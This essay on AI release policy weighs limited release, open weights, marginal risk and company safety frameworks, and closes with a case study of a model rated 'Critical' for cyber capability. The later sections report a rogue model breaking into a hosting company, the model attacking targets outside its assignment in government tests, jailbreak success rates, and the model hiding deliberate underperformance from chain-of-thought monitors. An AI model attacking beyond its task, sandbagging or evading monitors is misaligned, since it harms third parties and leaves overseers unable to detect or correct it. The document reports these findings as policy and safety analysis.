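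A second difference is the size of the first accident. Natalizumab harmed patients one at a time, so the manufacturer could withdraw it after three cases. Whether AI developers can also learn from small early accidents depends on the danger. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, expect AI hacking to cause minor harms before major ones, because attackers will be able to exploit easy flaws in weak systems before hard flaws in strong ones. They also note that existing reporting systems will pick up many of the attacks. With an engineered virus, the first case could be the start of a catastrophe. Conditional acceptance is therefore easier to defend for a model that is dangerous mainly because it can hack than for one that can help design a pathogen.

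Unlike the JC virus, attackers would also look for gaps in an AI company's vetting. Van Vroonhoven says that sabotage usually falls outside the scope of ISO 14971, though manufacturers can reasonably foresee some hacking. For many AI models, deliberate misuse is the main risk. A few months without incident after release are weaker evidence of safety for these models than for a drug, since attackers may still be working out how to get in.

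### Weighing the benefits of an AI model

The FDA had trial results on natalizumab's benefits, but AI developers rarely have comparable evidence. Caputo and colleagues report on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened to develop a common standard for sorting AI systems into levels of risk. In their report, they favour counting the benefits that society loses when a developer withholds a system. A developer could first work out the system's level of risk, then ask whether the benefits justify releasing it anyway.

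But Caputo and colleagues also conclude that nobody can yet make this comparison well. For example, AI will probably help with medical breakthroughs, but it is hard to predict how likely a particular system is to help cure cancer. Even a good forecast of benefits might be hard to compare with harms. Economic growth usually improves and lengthens lives, but there is no agreed way to weigh a rise in national income against deaths in a terrorist attack. They therefore recommend that the standard concentrate on harm until measurement improves.

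Other industries have tried to measure benefits and expected deaths on a common scale. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should outweigh one expected death. The regulators took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and used company revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because a developer might earn very little from a scientific discovery that helped millions of people.

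These difficulties are greatest for general release, where the benefits are spread over millions of users. Limited release can make the benefits easier to measure. If forty hospitals and power companies use a model to find software flaws, they can compare the number of serious flaws they repaired with the number they repaired before. It would still be hard to tell how many attacks the repairs prevented, but this comparison is closer to the objective evidence that makers of medical devices need than a claim that AI will cure diseases.

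Anthropic has already adopted a form of benefit-risk test. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes Risk Reports that give its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that a report needs extra approval, from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps govern Anthropic), if the decision to go ahead rests partly on how little risk the company adds to what already exists.

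This approach resembles the last steps of ISO 14971 more than the first. Under that standard, a medical device maker can weigh the benefits against the risk only after its product has failed criteria written in advance and further risk control has proved impracticable. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough, and asks instead for a strong argument for safety. That may be sensible while the science is immature, but without criteria outsiders cannot easily tell how large a risk the benefits are supposed to justify.

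### The conditions and what they do

Researchers and companies have proposed many conditions for releasing a risky model. The table sets eight of them beside the nearest equivalent for natalizumab.

| Condition | What it does for an AI model | Nearest equivalent for natalizumab |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | Reduces the number of people who could misuse the model | Registered prescribers, patients and infusion centres |
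| Permitted uses | Keeps the model to tasks with a high benefit for the risk | Use without other immune drugs, after other treatments had failed |
| Steps with criteria for widening | Limits the damage from a wrong estimate while evidence comes in | A clinical trial resumed four months before general marketing |
| Disclosure | Lets users and outsiders judge the remaining risk | A guide to the risks before every infusion |
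| Outside monitoring | Finds problems that the developer missed or had a reason to ignore | Periodic reports to the FDA |
| Incident reporting | Supplies the cases needed to correct the estimate | Regular reports on every patient's condition |
| Power to withdraw | Stops further use when a condition fails | The suspension of 2005 |
| End date | Makes the developer justify continuing | Renewal by the prescriber every six months |

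The Frontier Model Forum lists several of these conditions in a report on its members' safeguards, including identity checks, different levels of access and staged release. Vetting keeps some people out, but developers also use it to decide who may have a less restricted model. Anthropic, for example, plans to exempt some trusted users from the classifiers that block dangerous answers about chemical and biological weapons. A biologist working on vaccines may need such an exemption, but an impostor who passes the check gets more dangerous help than an ordinary customer could.

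Restrictions on use need enforcement. A contract that allows only defensive security work gives little protection if the model will attack any system a user names. The developer can add technical limits, such as running the model in an isolated environment where it can reach only the customer's own computers. Choosing uses with the largest benefit also helps. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a restricted model for finding software flaws, follows this reasoning.

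Each step in a widening release needs its own evidence. Feakins and colleagues explain that a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, covers a given use in a given environment, and that the developer should maintain it until the system is retired. A safety case for forty organisations with trained security staff doesn't cover four thousand small firms. The developer should therefore state in advance what it must observe before adding users, such as three months with no unexplained use of any account. Otherwise it may widen access only because time has passed and nobody has complained.

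Incident reports and outside monitoring matter most when circumstances change. Caputo and colleagues want developers and regulators to consider when a released system needs another assessment, for example when a skilled new group of attackers or a new jailbreaking method appears. They note that later improvements to the tools built around a model can also make it more dangerous. The original assessment would then be out of date even if the users and the model's parameters had not changed.

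Who does the monitoring also matters. Biogen Idec and its distributor ran TOUCH themselves and reported to the FDA, so the regulator depended partly on companies that earned money from every infusion. An AI developer has the same conflict of interest if it alone decides what counts as an incident. ISO 14971 requires monitoring to be ready before sale, which is a useful rule for AI too. A developer that is still negotiating with an outside monitor when the first customers get access has accepted the risk without meeting one of its own conditions.

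A release with an end date stops unless someone makes the case for continuing it, whereas a release with only a power to withdraw continues until someone finds a problem, wins the argument and ends access. TOUCH applies this principle twice, by making treatment depend on a returned checklist and a renewed authorisation. However, a missed deadline could cut off a hospital while it is repairing its systems, so the developer would need to start each review well before access expires.

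### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has a model that finds software flaws. The table gives invented monthly figures for three choices. The benefits and the loss are in the same units, which assumes away the problem that the Oxford experts could not solve. The loss is 20,000 units from a single disaster, such as a long failure of a national payment system.

| | General release | Limited release | No release |
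|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Chance of the loss | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Expected loss | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| Net value | −100 | +10 | 0 |

Limited release is the best choice on these figures because it removes 90% of the risk while giving up 70% of the benefit. This basic argument for limited release works whenever a small group of users accounts for a large share of the benefit and a small share of the risk.

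The advantage is fragile, though. The net value is negative if the chance of the loss under limited release is above 0.15%, rather than 0.1%. Now suppose the 0.1% holds only while access is limited to approved users, and there is a 10% chance that access leaks and raises the risk to the level of general release. The chance of the loss becomes 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%. The expected loss is then 38, and the net value falls from +10 to −8. If *q* is the chance of a leak, the net value is 10 − 180*q*, which is zero when *q* is about 5.6%. The decision therefore depends heavily on how often restricted access leaks in practice.

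Monitoring and the power to withdraw can recover some of this value. Suppose the leak happens at the start of the month, and the developer notices it and ends all access after two weeks. In a month with a leak, the developer gets half the benefit (15) and half the expected loss from general-level risk (100), for a net value of −85. The average over all months is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 85 = +0.5, so limited release is just worthwhile again. If the developer needs only one week, the average rises to about +4.8. But this works only if ending access also ends the danger, which it would not do if the thief had copied the model itself.

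The example also shows why an end date is useful. Users will probably repair the most serious flaws first. If the monthly benefit falls from 30 to 15 after half a year while the risk stays the same, the net value becomes −5 even without a leak. A developer that reconsiders only after an incident would let the release continue. The risk also accumulates, since a 0.1% chance each month adds up to nearly 6% over five years.

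A fixed limit can lead to a different decision. A limit of 0.05% a month on the chance of the loss would rule out limited release at 0.1%, whether the benefit is 30 units or 30,000. Supporters of conditional acceptance would say the limit wastes 10 units a month in the first case and almost 30,000 in the second. Supporters of the limit would reply that the developer's own figures are too unreliable to justify an exception.

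The calculation also treats one loss of 20,000 units as no worse than 20,000 losses of one unit each. Some regulators treat the single large loss as worse. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. If society gave the large loss in the example more than 1.5 times the weight used here, limited release would fail the benefit-risk test as well.

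The two approaches can be combined. A regulator could set a ceiling on the risk, and a developer whose model was below it would still have to show that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. The benefits could also influence the ceiling, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. In the example, a regulator that expected very valuable models could set the ceiling at 0.2% instead of 0.05%. Limited release with the 10% chance of a leak has a risk of 0.19%, so it would be below the new ceiling, but it would still fail the benefit-risk test unless the developer could detect a leak and end access quickly.

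## The case that restriction itself harms the public

Critics of restriction dispute the assumption that holding a model back leaves everyone where they were. That assumption is behind the net value of zero for "no release" in the invented figures for the flaw-finding model. The critics think it is dangerous for a few companies and governments to have an ability nobody else has, and that defenders without the model may face attackers who have something similar. They therefore object to selective access as well as to withholding.

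They disagree about what developers should do instead. Some want general release through the developer's own service, and others want open weights.

### Power in a few hands

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in August 2026 that concentrated control is a greater danger than wide access. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argues that a single owner of a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had such a system, people would use it to repair their own computer systems. On this view, the most dangerous course is for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

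Selective access creates a milder form of this problem. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the model used in Project Glasswing, to about 40 organisations, and Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* names Apple, Google and Microsoft among the launch partners. A smaller competitor of theirs had to wait. The investor Gavin Baker accused Anthropic of wanting a world in which only it and the US government decide who gets powerful AI. According to Fortune (2026), Baker based this on secondhand reports of a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

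The lawyer analogy works where a defender can use the same tool to cancel the attacker's advantage. That is plausible for much of software security, but having a good biology assistant doesn't protect anyone from an engineered virus. Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology. He wants tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments, and says developers should change course if harmful examples emerge. But the first harmful example could be a pandemic, and a developer that had already published the weights could change course only for its next model.

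The argument about power is also weaker against a halt that applies to everyone. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, whom Fortune (2026) quotes criticising Zuckerberg's essay, wants governments to facilitate a pause on advanced AI development. If that pause bound every company, none would gain the private advantage that a company gets by withholding a model from the public while still using it internally.

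Zuckerberg's own plan includes a short limited release to one very powerful user, the government. He proposes that companies give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model. He accepts that the government may need "some period of advantage".

### Defenders, researchers and poorer countries

A developer choosing forty partners will probably pick organisations whose failure would affect millions of people, rather than a town's water company or a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software. Zuckerberg calls such cases "the long tail of systems" and argues that society secures them by giving people hacking abilities.

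In July 2026, a rogue OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports that Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict work on cybersecurity. This is good evidence that blunt filters can hurt a legitimate defender in an emergency, but weaker evidence against vetted access, since a company with prior approval could have used a less restricted model. However, few small organisations will apply for approval before they have been attacked.

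Restriction can also hinder interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. This research often needs the model's parameters, which an ordinary online service doesn't provide. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that outsiders can use open weights to check a company's claims and to imitate real attackers more closely than they could through a service. They also describe benefits for poorer countries and neglected users. A hospital can keep its patients' data on its own computers, a clinic can work without a reliable internet connection, and local developers can adapt a model to a language that large companies ignore. The framework comes from Concordia AI and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in these benefits.

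The cost of running a large model limits how widely its benefits spread. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) describes Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that Meta released in October. It can run on two desktop computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. A health ministry could afford that, but a village clinic would probably have to rent the model from a hosting company. Tse and colleagues point out that the expense and skill required also limit misuse of the largest open models mainly to well-resourced groups. It is therefore hard to widen access for clinics without also widening it for criminals, since both would benefit from a cheaper model.

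### Marginal risk

Critics of restriction also argue that a new model often adds little danger to a world that already has search engines, hacking tools and other AI models. The *marginal risk* of a release is how much it raises or lowers a given risk compared with existing alternatives. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of greater openness should be judged by marginal risk.

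Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what releasing the weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
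6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The result depends heavily on the baseline, the alternatives with which the analyst compares the new model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* mentions two baselines, closed models and earlier technologies. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a new open-weight model that brings the number of successful attacks to 20 a year.

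| Baseline | Attacks a year without the new model | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary hacking tools | 10 | +10 |
| The same, plus closed AI models | 14 | +6 |
| The same, plus existing open-weight models | 18 | +2 |

The developer's claim that its model adds two attacks a year and a critic's claim that AI has doubled the number would both be true. The bottom row is the right comparison for a decision about one release, because those 18 attacks would happen anyway. But it doesn't show whether 20 attacks are tolerable. If society had set a limit of 15, the total would exceed it with or without the new model, and a developer that looked only at the marginal figure would miss this.

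The baseline can also change within weeks. In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. No model had completed it before Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported on 7 May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had then succeeded in 2 of 10. A difference of one success in ten runs means very little. Mythos offered attackers something new compared with the models available in early April, but much less a month later. How much less depends on GPT-5.5's safeguards, because the public version has stricter guardrails and an attacker may get less out of it than the testers did.

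The cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos made a marginal-risk argument in June, after a government directive had led Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. He had reviewed Amazon's analysis of research on Fable 5 and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, found no risks in it that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not also present. That is a serious objection to singling out Fable 5. His finding is weaker evidence about Mythos 5, since Anthropic had presented Fable as the safer version.

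Good measurements of marginal risk are scarce. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Models have improved a lot since then, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations don't compare models systematically with a baseline. A developer that claims its marginal risk is small should have to show that comparison, because missing evidence of added harm could just mean that nobody has looked for it.

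### Warnings as marketing and as an invitation to control

A company that calls its model too dangerous for the public also advertises the model's capability. Warnings may bring political advantages too. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means making regulation serve the companies it is supposed to restrain, for example through rules that a large company can afford to follow and a start-up can't. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

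Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, although two months earlier he had conceded part of Anthropic's case. He had complained that Amodei came to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", but added that there was "some truth to it", because the model did have advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also criticised Anthropic over Mythos in the spring of 2026, on the podcast Core Memory. Soon afterwards, on 7 May, OpenAI announced a restricted model of its own, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a limited preview for vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. They could use it to hunt for flaws, study malicious software and demonstrate that a flaw was real, but OpenAI still blocked tasks such as stealing passwords.

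By then both companies were reserving their least restricted hacking models for approved users, and they differed mainly in what they offered everyone else. Axios describes Anthropic's approach as more restrictive. OpenAI offered the public a version of GPT-5.5 with stricter guardrails and let companies apply for more access. This partly answers the complaint about excluded defenders, because a small firm could at least use the public version while applying for more access. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the government's request, but it objected to the government's role, saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

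There is some evidence that warnings invite political control. The Los Angeles Times reports that officials grew more concerned after Anthropic's warning about Mythos, and that some of President Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for the extra scrutiny. But officials might have reacted similarly once they saw what the model could do. The scrutiny also hurt Anthropic, whose Fable 5 had been unavailable for two weeks by late June, so if the warnings were a marketing strategy, part of it backfired badly.

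A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a warning is false. The critics have interests too, since Altman sells a competing product and Zuckerberg's company gains from wide distribution. The UK institute's tests are better evidence than anyone's motives, and they support the claim that Mythos could do something earlier models could not.

### What a developer cannot take back

The main reply to the open-weight position is that a developer can't recall published weights, so it is better to wait before publishing them. Suppose releasing a model has a 70% chance of bringing a net benefit of 10 units a month and a 30% chance of bringing a net loss of 20. The average is +1 a month, so publishing the weights immediately is worth 24 units over two years. Now suppose the developer first offers the model as a service for three months, with the same monthly results, then publishes the weights if the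 results are good and shuts the service down if they are bad. The first three months are worth 3 units on average and the remaining 21 are worth 0.7 × 10 × 21 = 147, for a total of 150.

The extra 126 units come from being able to stop. The calculation assumes that three months are enough to reveal the harm and that a service is as useful as open weights. Interpretability researchers would dispute the second assumption. The result is a reason not to publish weights immediately, but it barely weakens the case for general release through a service.

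Safeguards also offer less protection once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues explain that the model's safety training is then the only safeguard that still applies, and that one skilled team can remove it and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to download. They therefore want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after retraining, and to set lower capability thresholds than for a closed one. This also affects the choice of baseline, because if a developer publishes weights on the grounds that closed models already give attackers the same help, the open copies will remain available even if the closed models later get better safeguards.

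Small additions to risk can also accumulate, whether developers publish the weights or run a service. If each of the next ten releases raises the number of attacks by 10% above the level with the models already available, the 18 attacks a year in the table become about 47. Each developer could correctly say that its own model added little, partly because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Comparing every release with conditions on one fixed date would show the growth. The total could also fall if open models strengthened defenders faster than attackers, but that would need evidence too.

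Open-weight developers have accepted part of this reply. In February 2025 Meta said that open-sourcing AI "is not optional". It still supports open models, but in October 2026 it published the weights of Muse Spark Open and kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, explained that, for security and performance reasons, the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology.

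Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* shows why the form of release matters. Before safeguards, the original Muse Spark probably reached Meta's "high risk" category for chemical and biological dangers. Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for use inside its own assistant, with several layers of protection. People who download a model can run it without any protections outside the weights. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason and said it passed the company's release criteria, according to Mint. The most useful evidence would be tests on copies deliberately retrained to remove the safeguards.

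Z.AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners evaluated it first. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model as a service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The partners got the kind of head start that critics of restriction object to, but that advantage ended when everyone else could download the model.

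## Can the remaining risk be measured well enough to accept it?

Every position in this debate depends on an estimate of risk. A developer with a fixed risk limit has to know whether its model exceeds it. A developer that weighs benefits against risks has to estimate how large the risks are, and one that relies on marginal risk has to estimate the risk both with and without the release.

A risk estimate is good enough when its likely errors would not change the decision. Suppose the limit for some disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year. A developer that can only place its model's risk between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 can still accept it, because the whole range is below the limit. Another developer might narrow its range to between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000 and still not know whether to accept the risk, because the limit falls inside that range. A developer therefore has to set a limit before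 anyone can judge whether its estimate is good enough.

### Capability tests and expert judgement

To accept a risk, a developer needs to know how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, how much the safeguards reduce it, and how wrong each of these figures might be. Developers mostly have capability tests, which cover one part of the likelihood. In the earlier formula for successful attacks, *a* × *p* × (1 − *c*), these tests help to estimate *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds when no safeguard stops it. They give only a lower bound, as OpenAI acknowledges in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

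Developers know much less about *a*, the number of attempts. They can count only the misuse they catch, and before release there is nothing to count. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature and add that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The estimate leaves out any kind of attack that nobody has listed, however likely it is.

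Release decisions usually rely on categories of severity. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition helps staff decide which dangers to study, but it puts an attack that kills 5,000 people in the same category as one that kills five million. Society should accept a much lower probability of the larger attack. Experts have to use their own judgement to distinguish between harms in the same category, and two careful experts can reach very different conclusions.

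### The European rule for accepting risk

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has an unusually explicit rule for accepting risk. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025). OpenAI has signed it.

The rule applies to "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. For each one, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may also use the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so the company decides in advance what would count as more dangerous. Four risks always need tiers under the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, the company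 may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them, but it must then justify why those criteria keep each risk, and all the risks together, at an acceptable level.

The company must also leave a safety margin in case the danger changes after the assessment, for example because the model's abilities improve. The margin must also allow for users getting round the safeguards and for weaknesses in the assessment, for example when testers failed to bring out everything the model could do or when similar assessments have been wrong before.

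Such errors multiply, as an invented example shows. A developer expects 100 attempts a year to misuse its model, safeguards that stop 80% of them, and a 2% chance that any attempt they miss succeeds. That gives 100 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4 successful attacks a year, below a limit of one. But if better tools raise the chance of success to 4% and a new jailbreak reduces the share of attempts stopped to 60%, the expected number rises to 1.6. These two fairly small errors make the original estimate four times too low. To stay within the limit despite them, the developer would need an original estimate of no more than 0.25, which would require safeguards expected to stop at least 87.5% of attempts.

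Under the code, if a risk is not acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again. This applies to development and use as well as sale. The code also sets duties concerning outside assessors. Its main weakness is that each company chooses its own risk tiers and decides what safety margin is "appropriate", so one company could allow for a factor of two and another for a factor of ten.

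### How twelve companies define acceptable risk

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, checked the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, following the framework by Campos and colleagues. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, quotations from the company's framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

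Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 51% overall, but it varied a lot between the four parts of the assessment.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
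| Treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The bottom row matters most for accepting risk because it covers setting a tolerable level of risk and comparing the model with it. Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another, but none measures risk well enough to offer the others much to copy. All twelve scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without stating conditions that someone could check.

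The study graded what companies had written, so a low score doesn't prove that a company manages risk badly. A company may do more or less in practice than it promises. The graders checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and had to use their own judgement in scoring. Their criteria also came from their own organisation, since Campos works at SaferAI too. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Some companies, including Anthropic and Meta, have since rewritten their frameworks, so the exact scores are out of date. The finding on risk tolerance is more secure than the ranking, because Campos and colleagues reached much the same conclusion by reading the policies without scoring them, as did Collman and colleagues.

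### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" level

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 tested one of these frameworks on a model at the framework's highest danger level. Under the 2025 framework, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with no human help beyond a general goal, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. For such a model, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

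On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the level. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent.

Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It paused partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI was also still working on the framework update it had expected to finish before then,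 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) assigned Astra the Critical level and announced that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The rollout began two days later with organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

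It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own instruction. In its favour, it stopped the work that lacked adequate controls, wrote stricter requirements, and resumed under them. On a stricter reading, "halt further development" means all development, and OpenAI kept training Astra on a smaller scale in August. OpenAI could answer that Astra did not officially reach the level until 1 September. But if the official date decides when the halt begins, a company can avoid the halt by finishing its safeguards before it assigns the level. OpenAI assigned the level and declared the safeguards sufficient on the same day.

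A larger problem is that the framework gives no figure for the risk OpenAI will accept. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, considers the model's abilities, the possible harms, the safeguards, and the risk from other companies' models. It recommends release if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leadership decides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards required one level lower, at High. *Path to Astra* goes further than the framework by describing what the safeguards must do about malicious users and about a model that acts without permission, but it doesn't give a failure rate at which OpenAI would have refused to release the model.

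### What the evidence on Astra can support

The evidence that Astra is dangerous is strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's experts had the model attack a widely used browser without advice on how to do it. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

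Irregular, an outside company that tests the security of AI models, found less than OpenAI's experts did. It reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. OpenAI's experts and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", or Astra may have needed the extra time that OpenAI gave it. Either way, the decision to call the model Critical rested on expert judgement as well as test scores. OpenAI left a safety margin by choosing the more cautious reading.

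The safeguards' effect on this danger is harder to measure. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks designed to get help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try several jailbreaks. If each of ten different jailbreaks had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work 59% of the time. The real figure could be lower because OpenAI also runs filters outside the model and bans suspicious accounts, or higher if attackers invent better jailbreaks than those tested.

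OpenAI also hired four private organisations to attack the model together with its safeguards. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked them, which ordinary users can't. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that obtained help with writing attacks, and the company added protections against them. These results are encouraging, but they show what a few skilled teams could do before release, and criminals will have much more time to look for jailbreaks.

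These figures cannot be combined into a sound comparison of risk. Astra solved about 2.5 times as many of Irregular's challenges as Sol, and the share of jailbreaks that got past its refusals was about 4.8 times smaller. Multiplying these two ratios would suggest that Astra is about half as risky as Sol, but a solved challenge is not a successful attack, the two tests used different tasks, and Astra can attack targets where the harm would be greater. Even a sound calculation would show only that the risk had fallen, and Sol's risk might already have been too high. Most of the published safety results for Astra compare it with Sol, and none compares it with a stated limit.

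### Two tests that rank the models in opposite order

A model could also attack a system nobody asked it to attack. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute both tested for this. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and placed "honeypots", or tempting targets, around them to see whether the model would break into those instead of solving the task. The institute looked for supply-chain attacks, which spread through software that other organisations install, on targets outside the model's assignment. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, published by The Next Web in September 2026, reports the results.

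| | OpenAI's honeypot test | UK AI Security Institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | An attempt to attack surrounding systems | A completed attack that nobody had requested |
| Setting | Simulated benchmark environment | Full simulation |
| Safeguards | Cyber safeguards not blocking the model | OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% of tests | 6.3% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% of tests | 29.2% of runs |

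Astra looks far safer than Sol in OpenAI's test but far more dangerous in the institute's. Part of the difference could arise because OpenAI's test counted attempted attacks and the institute's counted completed ones. If Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the institute's runs and one attempt in nine succeeded, it would complete attacks in about 6% of runs. This doesn't explain Astra's results, because Astra made no attempt in OpenAI's test but must have attempted an attack in at least 29.2% of the institute's runs. Its behaviour therefore depends heavily on the situation, and a developer can't assume that good results in one setting will carry over to another.

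OpenAI added a similar warning to the system card on 9 September, six days after the release. It wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Neither test measures how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary use, because the released product has classifiers and a monitoring system switched on, and most customers don't ask for hacking. The institute's result does show that the release's safety depends on those safeguards, since the model's training did not reliably keep it within its assignment.

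One of these outer safeguards has become less reliable. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. In one experiment described in the system card, OpenAI told both models to answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly on purpose and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model covertly tried to underperform.

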